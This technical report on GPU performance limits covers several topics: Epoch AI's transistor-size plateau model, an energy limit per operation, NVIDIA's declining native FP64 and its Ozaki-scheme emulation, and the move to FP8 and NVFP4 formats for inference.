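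The 2021 forecast is hard to test because it gives no date. A new generation arrives about every two years, so three generations after the A100 would end in 2026 and five in 2030. Growth had already fallen to 79% a year between the A100 and the H100. The test should use dense figures per die. The forecast would be confirmed if growth fell to about 35% a year once NVIDIA stopped introducing shorter formats, and the remaining growth came from denser and faster transistors. Continued annual doubling without new formats would refute it. A fall to 15% would support the idea that designs mature but contradict the predicted rate.

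### A plateau set by transistor size

Epoch AI's forecast is the most explicit of the four about dates. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They considered 21 features, including clock rate and memory bandwidth, and found that two were enough to explain 95% of the variation in (the logarithm of) peak FP32 performance:

**log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process in nm)**

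The number of cores grew 29% a year and the process size shrank 14% a year. With both rates, the equation gives performance growth of 34% a year, about four-fifths of it from the increase in cores. The fastest GPUs improved more slowly, at 29% a year.

The equation works fairly well for later chips but underestimates them. For the H100, with 16,896 cores on a 5 nm-class process, it gives 47 TFLOPS, but the actual figure is 67. NVIDIA's Rubin has 224 SMs. If each has 128 cores, the equation gives 94 TFLOPS, while NVIDIA lists 130. Part of the difference probably comes from clock rates, which the equation leaves out.

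The forecast then sets a limit on each of the two features. Transistors cannot shrink forever, partly because they consist of atoms and partly because electrons can cross a very thin barrier even when a transistor is off, an effect called quantum tunneling. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu collected several estimates of the minimum size:

| Part of the transistor | Minimum size | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any silicon part | about 0.5 nm | Spacing of the repeating pattern in a silicon crystal |
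| Fin (the channel in a FinFET) | about 0.7 nm | Researchers built one from a single layer of material in 2020 |
| Insulator under the gate | 1.3 nm | 0.7 nm for an ideal layer, plus 0.6 nm for rough surfaces |
| Gate length | about 3 nm | A 2010 estimate for silicon circuits |

They treated 0.7 nm as a hard boundary and gave most of the probability to limits below 3 nm, with a median of 1.5 nm.

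After transistors stop shrinking, a manufacturer can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each. The lowest figure in the data was 600,000 transistors per core, and GPUs for AI had at least 2.4 million. The model assumes a limit that is probably between the two.

The researchers ran 1,000 simulations with different limits and growth rates. In each one, performance rose along the historical trend, slowed when transistors stopped shrinking, and levelled off when the number of transistors per core could not be reduced further. The median date was 2030 for the slowdown and 2033 for the plateau. Most simulations reached the plateau between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 FP32 TFLOPS.

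Several GPUs have already passed the lower end of this range. The table uses figures from NVIDIA and AMD.

| GPU | Year | FP32 peak (TFLOPS) | Dense FP16 peak (TFLOPS) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 2022 | 67 | 989 | 700 |
| AMD MI300X | 2023 | 163 | 1,307 | 750 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 157 | 2,517 | 1,400 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 2026 | 130 | 4,000 | about 1,800–2,300 |

These GPUs do not refute the forecast, because 100 TFLOPS was the bottom of the range it predicted for the plateau. They also reached that level partly in ways the model does not account for. It assumes that GPUs stay about the same size, but Rubin has two large dies, each providing 65 TFLOPS, slightly less than the H100's single die. AMD's chips also combine several dies, and AMD counts four operations per core per cycle, while NVIDIA counts two.

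FP32 performance has also stopped being a priority. The MI355X has a slightly lower FP32 peak than the MI300X but almost twice the FP16 peak. From the H100 to Rubin, NVIDIA's FP32 peak grew 18% a year and its dense FP16 peak grew 42%. The number of transistors per core has risen from 4.7 million on the H100 to about 11.7 million on Rubin, further from the model's limit, because NVIDIA uses many of the extra transistors for Tensor Cores and memory. Design choices could therefore cause an FP32 plateau long before transistors reach their minimum size, and AI performance could keep growing during that plateau.

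The model's weakest input is the process name, which it uses as a measure of transistor size. In a discussion of *Predicting GPU Performance* on the forum LessWrong, a reader recommended using transistor density instead. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had checked that process names shrank at about the same rate as the smallest part of a transistor, but the size of that part does not determine how closely transistors are packed. Ho and colleagues report that the gates on a "3 nm" process are 48 nm apart, and that the industry's 2022 roadmap expected this distance to fall only to 38 nm by 2037. If every spacing shrank in proportion, density would increase by a factor of 1.6, whereas going from 3 nm to the model's median limit of 1.5 nm implies a factor of four.

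The projected plateau also depends on which GPUs the model is applied to. For the median GPU instead of the fastest, the model projects a plateau of 300 to 5,000 TFLOPS, reached between 2032 and 2044, although a physical limit should be the same for both. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu noticed this problem and considered the median projection too high. In the LessWrong discussion, they also said they expected GPU progress to slow in the next decade but not stop, since manufacturers would find other ways to improve chips.

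### The energy limit

Ho and colleagues asked how many 4-bit operations a conventional chip could ever do with one joule of energy. This limit affects the cost of computing as well as its speed. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips become much cheaper, electricity will set a minimum price for each operation.

In their model, a chip uses energy to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them:

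**energy per operation = N × Q + N × L × C × V²**

N is the number of transistors that switch, and each switch also charges one wire. The other quantities are in the table.

| Quantity | Range at the limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors switched per operation (N) | 30–3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and about a tenth switch in a cycle |
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Minimum energy to handle a bit reliably |
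| Wire length per switch (L) | 12.5–190 nm | Five times the distance between gates |
| Wire capacitance (C) | 0.2–2 picofarads per cm | Present value of 2, with at most a tenfold improvement |
| Voltage (V) | 0.1–0.6 volts | About 0.7 volts today |

The range for Q starts from Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum heat released by erasing one bit. That minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. At that energy, random thermal motion would often flip the bit, so a reliable transistor needs 10 to 100 times as much.

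Voltage has a similar practical minimum. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but its current when on would be only about four times its current when off. Correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy savings. Earlier studies found that total energy is lowest at around 0.2 volts. Below that, circuits become so slow that they lose more energy to leakage during each operation than they save on switching.

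The logarithmic midpoints of the ranges give about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for switching and a similar amount for wires, or 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations from the ranges and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. This is about half as high because an unfavorable value for either transistors or wires is enough to make the total energy large.

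The H100 does 1.4 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule. To convert the 4-bit limit to FP16, Ho and colleagues assumed that a 16-bit operation needs 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, because the size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. This gives a limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation either way gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, the historical rate they cite, it would reach the 207-fold limit in about 2043.

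The factor of 16 is too high for a complete GPU. NVIDIA lists 35 PFLOPS of dense FP4 performance for Rubin and 4 PFLOPS of FP16, a ratio of 8.75. With that ratio, the possible improvement over the H100 would be about 380-fold.

Leaving out memory has a larger effect in the opposite direction. By the researchers' own figures, reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules, so reading a 4-bit number takes about 20, as much energy as about 94,000 operations at the estimated limit. Unless memory also became far more efficient, a program would have to use each number it fetched tens of thousands of times before arithmetic used more energy than memory. The 207-fold figure is therefore an upper limit for arithmetic, and most programs would gain much less.

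The limit also applies only to chips that turn the energy stored in their circuits into heat each time they switch, as all current processors do. Reversible computing, which would recover and reuse most of that energy, could in principle exceed the limit. Ho and colleagues excluded it because it would require very different circuits.

### Comparing the three kinds of limit

The forecasts differ greatly in how much room for improvement remains. At 35% growth a year, GPUs would take 1 to 3 years to get from their 2018 level to Fuchs and Wentzlaff's ceiling, 1 to 9 years to get from the H100's FP32 peak to Epoch AI's plateau, and about 18 years to get from the H100's efficiency to the energy limit. These figures measure different things, but their order is plausible because designers can use up the best ideas for one task within a few chip generations, while shrinking transistors and saving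 energy take decades.

The limits also affect one another. In the energy model, the midpoint estimate of efficiency falls by a factor of about 2.5 if gates stay 38 nm apart, and by a factor of 10 if each operation switches 3,000 transistors instead of 300. The energy limit therefore depends more on how many transistors each operation switches than on how small the transistors are.

Current GPUs are far from simple by this standard. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it does in a cycle, while a 16-bit multiplier needs only about 4,800. Many of the remaining transistors store data or handle other formats, so designers could not remove them all. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that design gains were almost exhausted. Dally's low estimate of overhead covers only the energy used to handle instructions, not most of the energy a chip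 uses to store and move data.

A slowdown could also come long before any physical limit. If efficiency improved by only 15% a year, roughly the rate TSMC's recent processes provide, a 207-fold gain over the H100 would take about 38 years, until 2060.

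## Double-precision performance from 2020 to 2026

Dally and colleagues expected FP64 performance to keep growing at about 35% a year after 2020. It grew much faster until 2022, when the H100 more than tripled the A100's peak, but then stalled. Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 flagship, has a peak of 33 TFLOPS for ordinary FP64 arithmetic, slightly below the H100's. For matrix multiplication, NVIDIA now relies on emulation, software that assembles an FP64 result from many low-precision operations. Emulation reached 175 TFLOPS on Rubin in the company's tests, but it does little for programs that rarely multiply matrices.

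### FP64 peaks after the A100

The table combines NVIDIA's published figures for Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin with figures for two other chips. The B300 figure comes from *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026), which cites NVIDIA's data sheet. Rubin's native matrix figure is an estimate from a test in which emulation at 175 TFLOPS was 5.5 times as fast as the FP64 hardware.

| GPU | Year | Ordinary FP64 (TFLOPS) | Native matrix FP64 (TFLOPS) | Emulated matrix FP64 (TFLOPS) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Ordinary GFLOPS per billion transistors |
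|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 9.7 | 19.5 | | 2.0 | 179 |
| H100 | 2022 | 34 | 67 | | 3.4 | 425 |
| B200 | 2024 | 40 | 40 | 150 | 8 | 192 |
| B300 | 2025 | 1.2 | 1.2 | | 8 | 6 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 33 | about 32 | 200 | 22 | 98 |

The H100's ordinary peak corresponds to 64 FP64 units in each SM:

**132 × 64 × 2 × 1.98 GHz = 33.5 TFLOPS**

The H100 has twice as many double-precision units per SM as the A100, 22% more SMs, and a 40% faster clock. Together, these changes multiply peak double-precision performance by 3.4. As in the A100, Tensor Cores double the rate for matrix multiplication.

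Tensor Cores no longer double peak FP64 performance in Blackwell. The B200 has the same peak with and without them, so FP64 matrix multiplication fell from 67 TFLOPS on Hopper to 40. Ordinary FP64 rose by about a fifth, but the B200 has two dies, each with a peak of only 20 TFLOPS. The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* gives 30 TFLOPS for the B100, another Blackwell model, and says many customers would pay more than for Hopper and get less FP64 performance.

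Blackwell's fastest version has a peak FP64 performance of 45 TFLOPS, a third less than the H100's matrix peak of 67. According to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Shares Blackwell GPU Compute Stats*, NVIDIA advertised in 2024 that Blackwell had 30% more FP64 performance than Hopper. That figure compares Blackwell's 45 TFLOPS with the H100's ordinary peak of 34.

The B300 has almost no FP64 hardware. If its FP32 peak is close to the B200's 80 TFLOPS, its FP64 peak is about 1/64 of that, an even smaller fraction than Maxwell's 1/32. Rubin's ordinary FP64 peak is back to the H100's level but still below the B200's. Rubin's FP32 peak is four times its FP64 peak, while the H100's is only twice, so Rubin probably has 32 FP64 units per SM, like the A100.

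Rubin looks worse per watt. Its 33 TFLOPS at 1,800 to 2,300 watts works out to 14 to 18 GFLOPS per watt, about the same as the P100 of 2016 and well below the H100's 48. A program that uses only the FP64 units leaves much of Rubin idle and should draw less than full power, so the gap in practice should be smaller.

### Growth compared with the 35% forecast

At 35% a year, the A100's ordinary peak would have reached 59 TFLOPS by 2026. Rubin has a little over half of that.

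| Measure | A100 (2020) | Rubin (2026) | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FP64 (TFLOPS) | 9.7 | 33 | 23% |
| Native matrix FP64 (TFLOPS) | 19.5 | about 32 | 9% |
| Emulated matrix FP64, measured (TFLOPS) | 19.5 (native) | 175 | 44% |
| Emulated matrix FP64, listed peak (TFLOPS) | 19.5 (native) | 200 | 47% |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.0 | 22 | 49% |

The rate of change depends heavily on the years chosen. From the H100 to Rubin, ordinary FP64 performance fell by about 1% a year and native FP64 matrix multiplication performance by 17% a year. From the A100 to the B300 in 2025, ordinary FP64 performance fell by 34% a year.

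With emulation, matrix multiplication got 44% faster a year, the same rate as between 2010 and 2020. Memory bandwidth grew 49% a year, up from about 30% in that decade. Simulations limited by memory bandwidth may therefore have gained more since 2020 than in an average six-year period before, provided the chip has enough FP64 units to keep up. Programs fared worse if they need a lot of FP64 arithmetic that can't be written as large matrix multiplications.

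AMD's chips suggest that the technology would have allowed faster growth in FP64 performance. Mujtaba gives 81.7 TFLOPS of FP64 for the MI300X of 2023, more than twice the H100's ordinary peak. AMD projects 288 TFLOPS for the MI430X, expected in 2027. If the chip meets that figure, AMD's ordinary FP64 performance will have grown 37% a year over four years, close to the rate that Dally and colleagues forecast for NVIDIA.

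### What FP64 costs in area and sales

An FP64 number has a 53-bit significand, so multiplying two of them takes 53² = 2,809 one-bit products. FP16 takes 121 and the more precise version of FP8 takes 16. By this measure, the circuits for one FP64 multiplier could instead form 23 FP16 multipliers or about 175 FP8 ones.

Dally's circuit areas for a 45 nm process give a rough estimate of how much of the H100's die its FP64 units occupy. Scaling his FP32 multiplier by the square of the significand length and his adder by the length itself gives about 0.047 mm² for an FP64 multiply-add unit. The H100 can do 16,896 FP64 multiply-adds per cycle with its Tensor Cores and 8,448 without them. Transistor density rose about 17-fold from Fermi to the H100. The FP64 units would therefore cover about 45 mm² if the Tensor Cores share circuits with the other FP64 units and about 70 mm² if they don't, or 6–8%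 of the die. The estimate leaves out registers and wiring, so the actual area could be larger.

Even at six percent of a die, FP64 hardware is only worth including if it brings in more sales than Tensor Cores would in the same area. A company that runs language models has no use for FP64, and Matsuoka describes the data-center GPU market as turning decisively toward AI. He writes that NVIDIA rebalanced the B300's Tensor Cores toward its 4-bit format, NVFP4.

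AMD made the opposite choice with the MI430X, which has 8.7 times Rubin's ordinary FP64 peak but an FP4 peak of 9.2 PFLOPS, about a quarter of Rubin's dense figure. AMD sells a separate chip, the MI455X, to AI customers. In November 2026, NVIDIA also announced a GPU for simulation, Rubin HPC, which it expects to release in 2028. Peddie (2026), in *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation*, reports that it has hardware for fetching scattered data faster and over 50,000 CUDA cores, compared with about 29,000 in Rubin if each SM has 128. NVIDIA has not disclosed Rubin HPC's FP64 peak.

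### How the Ozaki scheme works

NVIDIA's emulation uses the Ozaki scheme, which takes its name from the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. The company added it to cuBLAS, its library of matrix routines, in October 2025. The first version of the scheme, Ozaki-I, multiplies two FP64 matrices in four steps:

1. Scale each row of the first matrix and each column of the second by a power of two, so that all their numbers become integers.
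2. Cut each integer into short slices, usually of 8 bits.
3. Multiply every slice of the first matrix by every slice of the second on Tensor Cores. The products are whole numbers and the totals have 32 bits, so there is no rounding.
4. Shift each result to its proper place value and add them all.

The same steps work in decimal. Take the row (3.14, 0.27) and the column (1.62, 2.05). Multiplying by 100 gives the integers (314, 27) and (162, 205). Cutting them into slices of two digits gives high slices of (3, 0) and (1, 2), and low slices of (14, 27) and (62, 5). There are four products to calculate:

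| Slices | Calculation | Result | Place value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High × high | 3×1 + 0×2 | 3 | 10,000 |
| High × low | 3×62 + 0×5 | 186 | 100 |
| Low × high | 14×1 + 27×2 | 68 | 100 |
| Low × low | 14×62 + 27×5 | 1,003 | 1 |

The sum is 30,000 + 18,600 + 6,800 + 1,003 = 56,403. Dividing by 100 twice to undo the scaling gives 5.6403, which is exact. Leaving out the last product would avoid a quarter of the multiplications but give 5.54.

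More slices preserve more digits but require more multiplications. Seven 8-bit slices hold a sign and 55 bits, enough for FP64's 53-bit significand when the numbers in a row are of similar size. Multiplying two numbers split this way involves 49 pairs of slices, but the software can skip those too small to affect the result, which leaves 28. The B200's dense INT8 peak is about 4,500 TOPS, twice its FP16 peak. Dividing 4,500 by 28 gives about 161 TFLOPS, close to the 150 that NVIDIA lists. Five slices hold a sign and 39 bits and need only 15 multiplications.

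A newer version, Ozaki-II, replaces slices with remainders. Take the sum 3×14 + 5×20 = 142. Doing the same calculation with only the remainders after division by 7 gives 3×0 + 5×6 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 2. Using 11 and 13 in place of 7 gives remainders of 10 and 12. Because 7, 11 and 13 have no common factors, the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that 142 is the only number from 0 to 1,000 that leaves all three remainders.

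Ozaki-II needs only one matrix multiplication per divisor, since there are no pairs to combine. The sum of a few thousand products of 53-bit numbers has about 118 bits, and a divisor close to 256 contributes about 8 of them. Roughly 15 divisors are therefore enough, which means about half the 28 matrix multiplications in Ozaki-I. In a test on GB200, which pairs Blackwell GPUs with a conventional processor, NVIDIA (2026) found Ozaki-II twice as fast as Ozaki-I.

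Neither version depends on INT8. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) describes an implementation on FP8 Tensor Cores that also does the slicing and final additions in integer arithmetic, so it would run on a chip with no FP64 hardware. Hayashi and Hoshino (2026), in *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores*, used FP4. The format can represent only 15 values, but doubling them gives 0, ±1, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±6, ±8 and ±12, which cover every remainder after division by 13. The missing 5, for example, is equivalent to −8. On an RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card for workstations and servers, their program was about as fast as an existing FP8 version, and faster for matrices with 16,384 rows and columns.

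### Wide ranges and special values

When the numbers in a row differ greatly in size, scaling the whole row at once means either using more bits or losing digits. If the largest number is a million times the smallest, keeping every digit of both takes 20 additional bits. Ozaki-I then needs ten slices and 55 products, almost twice the usual work. Dropping the small number's last digits can be harmless, but not if the matching number in the column is very large or if the larger products cancel out. FP64 covers such a wide range that no practical number of slices guarantees an accurate result for every input.

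The format also has codes for infinity and for invalid results, such as zero divided by zero, which have no integer equivalent. In a talk for NVIDIA, Bayraktar (2025) described safeguards that send difficult cases to the native FP64 hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS*, the library first examines the matrices to work out how many bits they need, and it switches to native FP64 if emulation would be slower or the matrices are small.

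The speed after such a fallback depends on the hardware. A program on Rubin would drop from 175 to 32 TFLOPS, which is inconvenient, but on the B300 it would drop to 1.2 TFLOPS.

### Tests of accuracy, speed and power

Emulation can be more accurate than native FP64, because native hardware rounds repeatedly while adding the products. In NVIDIA's tests with BerkeleyGW, a program for studying electrons in materials, emulated results stayed well within the accepted error of 10⁻¹⁰. The library estimated that the inputs needed more than 55 bits, but limiting them to 55 made the program faster and still kept the results within that tolerance.

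Quantum Espresso, another materials program, worked with even fewer bits. On an RTX PRO 6000, the program ran 1.5 times as fast as with native FP64 when the library chose the precision. With 39 bits, it ran almost 3 times as fast, and the results agreed to 12 significant digits. These tests are encouraging, but a scientist would have to repeat them for each new program before lowering the precision by hand.

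In November 2026 NVIDIA published results for Ozaki-II on its two latest GPU generations. CCSD is a method for calculating the energy of molecules. Its mixed-precision version does part of the calculation at lower precision.

| Program | Speed relative to native FP64, GB200 | Speed relative to native FP64, Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplication | 3.9× | 5.5× |
| CCSD, full FP64 accuracy | 1.4× | 2× |
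| CCSD, mixed precision | 3.5× | 5× |
| BerkeleyGW | 3.9× | 6.6× |

BerkeleyGW speeds up more on Rubin than ordinary matrix multiplication does, partly because it uses complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Multiplying two complex matrices normally takes four real matrix multiplications, but a new method in the library takes two.

CCSD at full accuracy gains less because emulation speeds up only part of the program. If its matrix multiplication ran 5.5 times as fast on Rubin and the whole program ran twice as fast, matrix multiplication took about 61% of the original run time. Making it infinitely fast would then make the program only 2.6 times as fast.

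Emulation also looks better against Rubin's native FP64 than against older chips, because Rubin's native matrix rate is only half the H100's peak of 67 TFLOPS. Emulation at 175 TFLOPS is 2.6 times the H100's peak, a gain of 27% a year over four years.

Power efficiency follows a similar pattern. Dongarra and colleagues, several of whom work at NVIDIA, ran Linpack on a B200 with seven slices. Emulation nearly doubled the speed, from 34.5 to 68.4 TFLOPS, and raised efficiency from 41.7 to 71.3 GFLOPS per watt. But in the same paper an H200, a Hopper GPU, solved a large system of equations in native FP64 at 78 GFLOPS per watt. The comparison is inexact because the H200's equations had complex numbers. Still, emulation on Blackwell seems to have done little more than recover the efficiency of Hopper's FP64 Tensor Cores. The Linpack test used the older Ozaki-I, and Ozaki-II should do better.

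Rubin may be capable of more than the 200 TFLOPS peak that NVIDIA lists. Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, calculates that emulation with FP8 takes 37 low-precision operations for each FP64 operation. Rubin's dense FP8 peak of 17,500 TFLOPS would then allow 473 TFLOPS. He suspects that the GPU spends much of its time converting the inputs into remainders. For n×n matrices, conversion work grows with n² and multiplication work with n³, so conversion takes up a smaller share of the work as matrices get larger. He estimates that conversion is the bottleneck on Rubin for matrices smaller than about 1,200 × 1,200, and that even very large matrices would reach only about half of the 473 TFLOPS. These estimates are weaker evidence than the measured 175 TFLOPS because they come from a model and because NVIDIA's library uses integer Tensor Cores instead of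 FP8.

### The dispute over emulation

NVIDIA argues that scientific programs usually reach their highest FP64 speeds in matrix multiplication, where emulation works. It says other FP64 code is mostly limited by memory bandwidth, so a GPU needs only enough FP64 units to use that bandwidth fully.

A calculation shows when the second argument holds. A program's speed cannot exceed the lower of the chip's peak arithmetic rate and the chip's memory bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the program does per byte of memory traffic. Matsuoka's example is a simulation that updates each point on a grid from its six neighbors, at about 0.5 operations per byte. The table gives the limit for that program, for one that does 4 operations per byte, and for matrix multiplication.

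| Program | H100 (TFLOPS) | B300 (TFLOPS) | Rubin (TFLOPS) | MI430X (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid simulation, 0.5 operations per byte | 1.7 | 1.2 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 operations per byte | 14 | 1.2 | 33 | 93 |
| Large matrix multiplication | 67 | 1.2, or 135 emulated (modeled) | 175 emulated (measured) | 288 |

NVIDIA's argument holds for Rubin in the grid simulation. Memory limits Rubin to 11 TFLOPS, a third of what its FP64 units can do, and the MI430X would be only 6% faster despite its much higher peak. The argument fails for the B300, whose memory could support 4 TFLOPS but whose FP64 units can do only 1.2. The MI430X has a large advantage in programs that do more than about 1.5 operations per byte, because above that point Rubin is limited by its FP64 units. If AMD's projection is accurate, the MI430X would also multiply matrices faster than Rubin does with emulation.

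It is less clear how many programs benefit from emulation. TechBriefly's *nvidia rubin gpus 200 teraflops fp64 from software emulation* (2026) reports that Nicholas Malaya, a researcher at AMD, thinks 60–70% of scientific workloads would gain little. By November, AMD was making a stronger claim. *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* (Kampman, 2026) reports that the company told a supercomputing conference that Ozaki schemes suit less than 10% of workloads. NVIDIA says that many simulations spend most of their time on matrix multiplication, which could be true even if AMD's figure is right. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. According to Dataconomy, Malaya has called for a shared set of test applications, which would provide better evidence. AMD is also exploring emulation on its own MI355X.

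AMD also complains that emulation triples memory use. That is plausible for Ozaki-II, since storing 15 one-byte remainders beside the original 8-byte number takes 23 bytes in total. Software can reduce the overhead by converting a matrix in blocks, and NVIDIA has said it is working on lowering memory requirements. In *Ozaki scheme*, Lockwood considers the overhead serious because many simulations already fill the available memory.

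Matsuoka argues that FP8 Tensor Cores could eventually do most of the matrix work in simulations, including work now limited by memory speed, if programs convert numbers on the chip instead of storing the converted copies. He concedes that multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector should stay on native FP64 for now, because each number is used too few times to justify the conversion. Three-dimensional Fourier transforms, which many fluid simulations use, are another exception. For a grid with 1,024 points on each side, he estimates that emulation on a B300 would take 63–87 milliseconds, compared with 12.9 if memory speed were the only limit. Emulation would still be faster than the B300's native FP64.

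In *The AI era is pulling FP64 hardware away from scientific HPC*, a discussion among Fortran programmers, Stefano doubts the accuracy and speed of emulation and worries about the work it would require of small teams. A program that already calls cuBLAS for its matrix products needs no changes, but one with its own loops would need rewriting, and many calculations have no efficient matrix form.

Supercomputing centers are buying both kinds of chip. NVIDIA (2026) named the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany and two American laboratories, the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center and Los Alamos, as customers for Rubin. The company advertised 5 PFLOPS of native FP64 for a rack of up to 144 GPUs, or about 35 TFLOPS per GPU. AMD expects the MI430X to power Discovery at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and two European machines, Alice Recoque and Herder.

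## Peak inference performance from 2022 to 2026

From the H100 to Rubin, NVIDIA's peak dense performance in the shortest available number format rose 18-fold in four years, or 105% a year. In FP16 it rose only fourfold. Most of the difference comes from NVIDIA introducing FP4 in 2024 and devoting a growing share of each chip to short formats. NVIDIA also put two dies in each package and raised the power limit about threefold.

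NVIDIA's advertised figures therefore do not show the slowdown that Dally and colleagues forecast in 2021. However, FP16 performance per die has grown about 36% a year since 2020, almost exactly the rate they expected after the slowdown.

### Peaks in each format

The H100 figures in the table come from NVIDIA's product page, and those for later GPUs come from NVIDIA's specifications for eight-GPU servers. Peaks are in TFLOPS, with the dense figure before the sparse one.

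| GPU | Year | Dies | TDP (watts) | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 700 | 989 / 1,979 | 1,979 / 3,958 | none |
| B200 | 2024 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,250 / 4,500 | 4,500 / 9,000 | 9,000 / 18,000 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2 | about 1,100 | 2,250 / 4,500 | 4,500 / 9,000 | 13,500 / 18,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | about 1,800–2,300 | 4,000 / about 8,000 | 17,500 / about 34,000 | 35,000 / 50,000 |

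NVIDIA's current specifications give no sparse FP16 or FP8 figures for Rubin. The ones in the table come from an earlier preliminary list by NVIDIA.

Rubin's power range comes from AgentWiki, but it can be checked against NVIDIA's data center figures. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into a 100-megawatt data center, which allows 2,500 watts for each. If that also has to cover conventional processors, networking and cooling, the GPUs probably have to run well below 2,300 watts.

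The B200 and B300 also come in faster versions for racks of 72 GPUs. According to NVIDIA, the faster B200 reaches 10,000 TFLOPS of dense FP4 at up to 1,200 watts, and the faster B300 reaches 15,000 at up to 1,400 watts. The faster B200 needs 20% more power than the standard version for 11% more performance, as one would expect if it runs at a higher clock rate and voltage.

Several published comparisons mix dense and sparse figures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists a dense 4.5 PFLOPS of FP8 for the B200 and a sparse 10 for the B300, although the FP8 peak did not change between equivalent versions. AgentWiki describes Rubin's 50 PFLOPS of FP4 as five times Blackwell's, but this compares Rubin's sparse peak with Blackwell's dense one. Rubin's peak is 3.5 times that of the faster B200 if both figures are dense and 2.5 times if both are sparse.

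### What FP8 added

The H100 was the first NVIDIA GPU with FP8, but its INT8 peak is just as high. FP8 therefore did not raise the peak in Dally's inference series, which already used the INT8 figure for the A100. FP8 did make 8-bit arithmetic usable for more networks.

Integers are evenly spaced, so they represent small values poorly. For example, 1.5 must be rounded to 1 or 2, an error of one third. Floating-point values are closer together near zero, where most of a network's weights are. Dally, in his 2026 talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, put the worst relative error at 33% for a 4-bit integer format and 13% for a floating-point one.

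A company that had used FP16 on the A100 because INT8 was too inaccurate could switch to FP8 on the H100. This raised its peak dense throughput per GPU from 312 to 1,979 TFLOPS, a factor of 6.3, compared with a factor of 3.2 for a company already using INT8.

### How FP4 represents a network

FP4's 15 values are 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Software divides a network's weights by a scale factor before rounding them to these values, and the chip later multiplies by the same factor. If a whole layer shares one factor, a few large weights determine that factor, and many of the small weights round to zero.

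NVFP4, NVIDIA's version of the format, gives each block of 16 numbers its own scale factor, stored in FP8. NVIDIA's *Introducing NVFP4 for Efficient and Accurate Low-Precision Inference* compares it with MXFP4, an industry standard in which 32 numbers share a scale factor, which must be a power of two.

The table shows the values four weights from one block would have after conversion. It assumes the largest weight in the layer is 6, so a single factor for the layer would be 1.

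| Method | Scale factor | First weight | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | | 0.07 | −0.20 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| One factor for the layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Power of two (MXFP4) | 1/16 | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| FP8 factor (NVFP4) | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.21 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

With NVFP4, the largest weight in the block scales to 0.42 ÷ 0.07 = 6, the largest FP4 value. With MXFP4, it scales to 0.42 × 16 = 6.72, which the software has to reduce to 6. FP8 scale factors cover a limited range, so NVFP4 adds one FP32 factor for each whole array.

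In NVFP4, the 8-bit factor adds half a bit to each of the 16 numbers that share it, for a total of 4.5 bits per number. A network in NVFP4 therefore needs about 56% as much memory as in FP8. MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number.

Software can also choose a scaling factor too small for the largest numbers and reduce those numbers to the maximum the format can represent. This makes them less accurate, but the small numbers, which are far more common, round to closer values. Dally said in his 2026 talk that the best choice of factor makes four bits almost as accurate as six, and that scaling small blocks separately improves accuracy about as much as one more bit would.

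### Accuracy in tests

NVIDIA converted DeepSeek-R1-0528, a large language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, from FP8 to NVFP4 without retraining it. Accuracy fell by 1% or less across seven tests. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the scores. The model's score fell from 85 to 84 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and from 81 to 80 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It rose from 89 to 91 on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, probably by chance, since the contest has few problems.

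Most of this evidence comes from NVIDIA, which also published the work of Huang and colleagues. Nota AI's *NVIDIA Blackwell* also reports a negligible loss of accuracy, on an RTX PRO 6000, but Nota AI is a vendor too.

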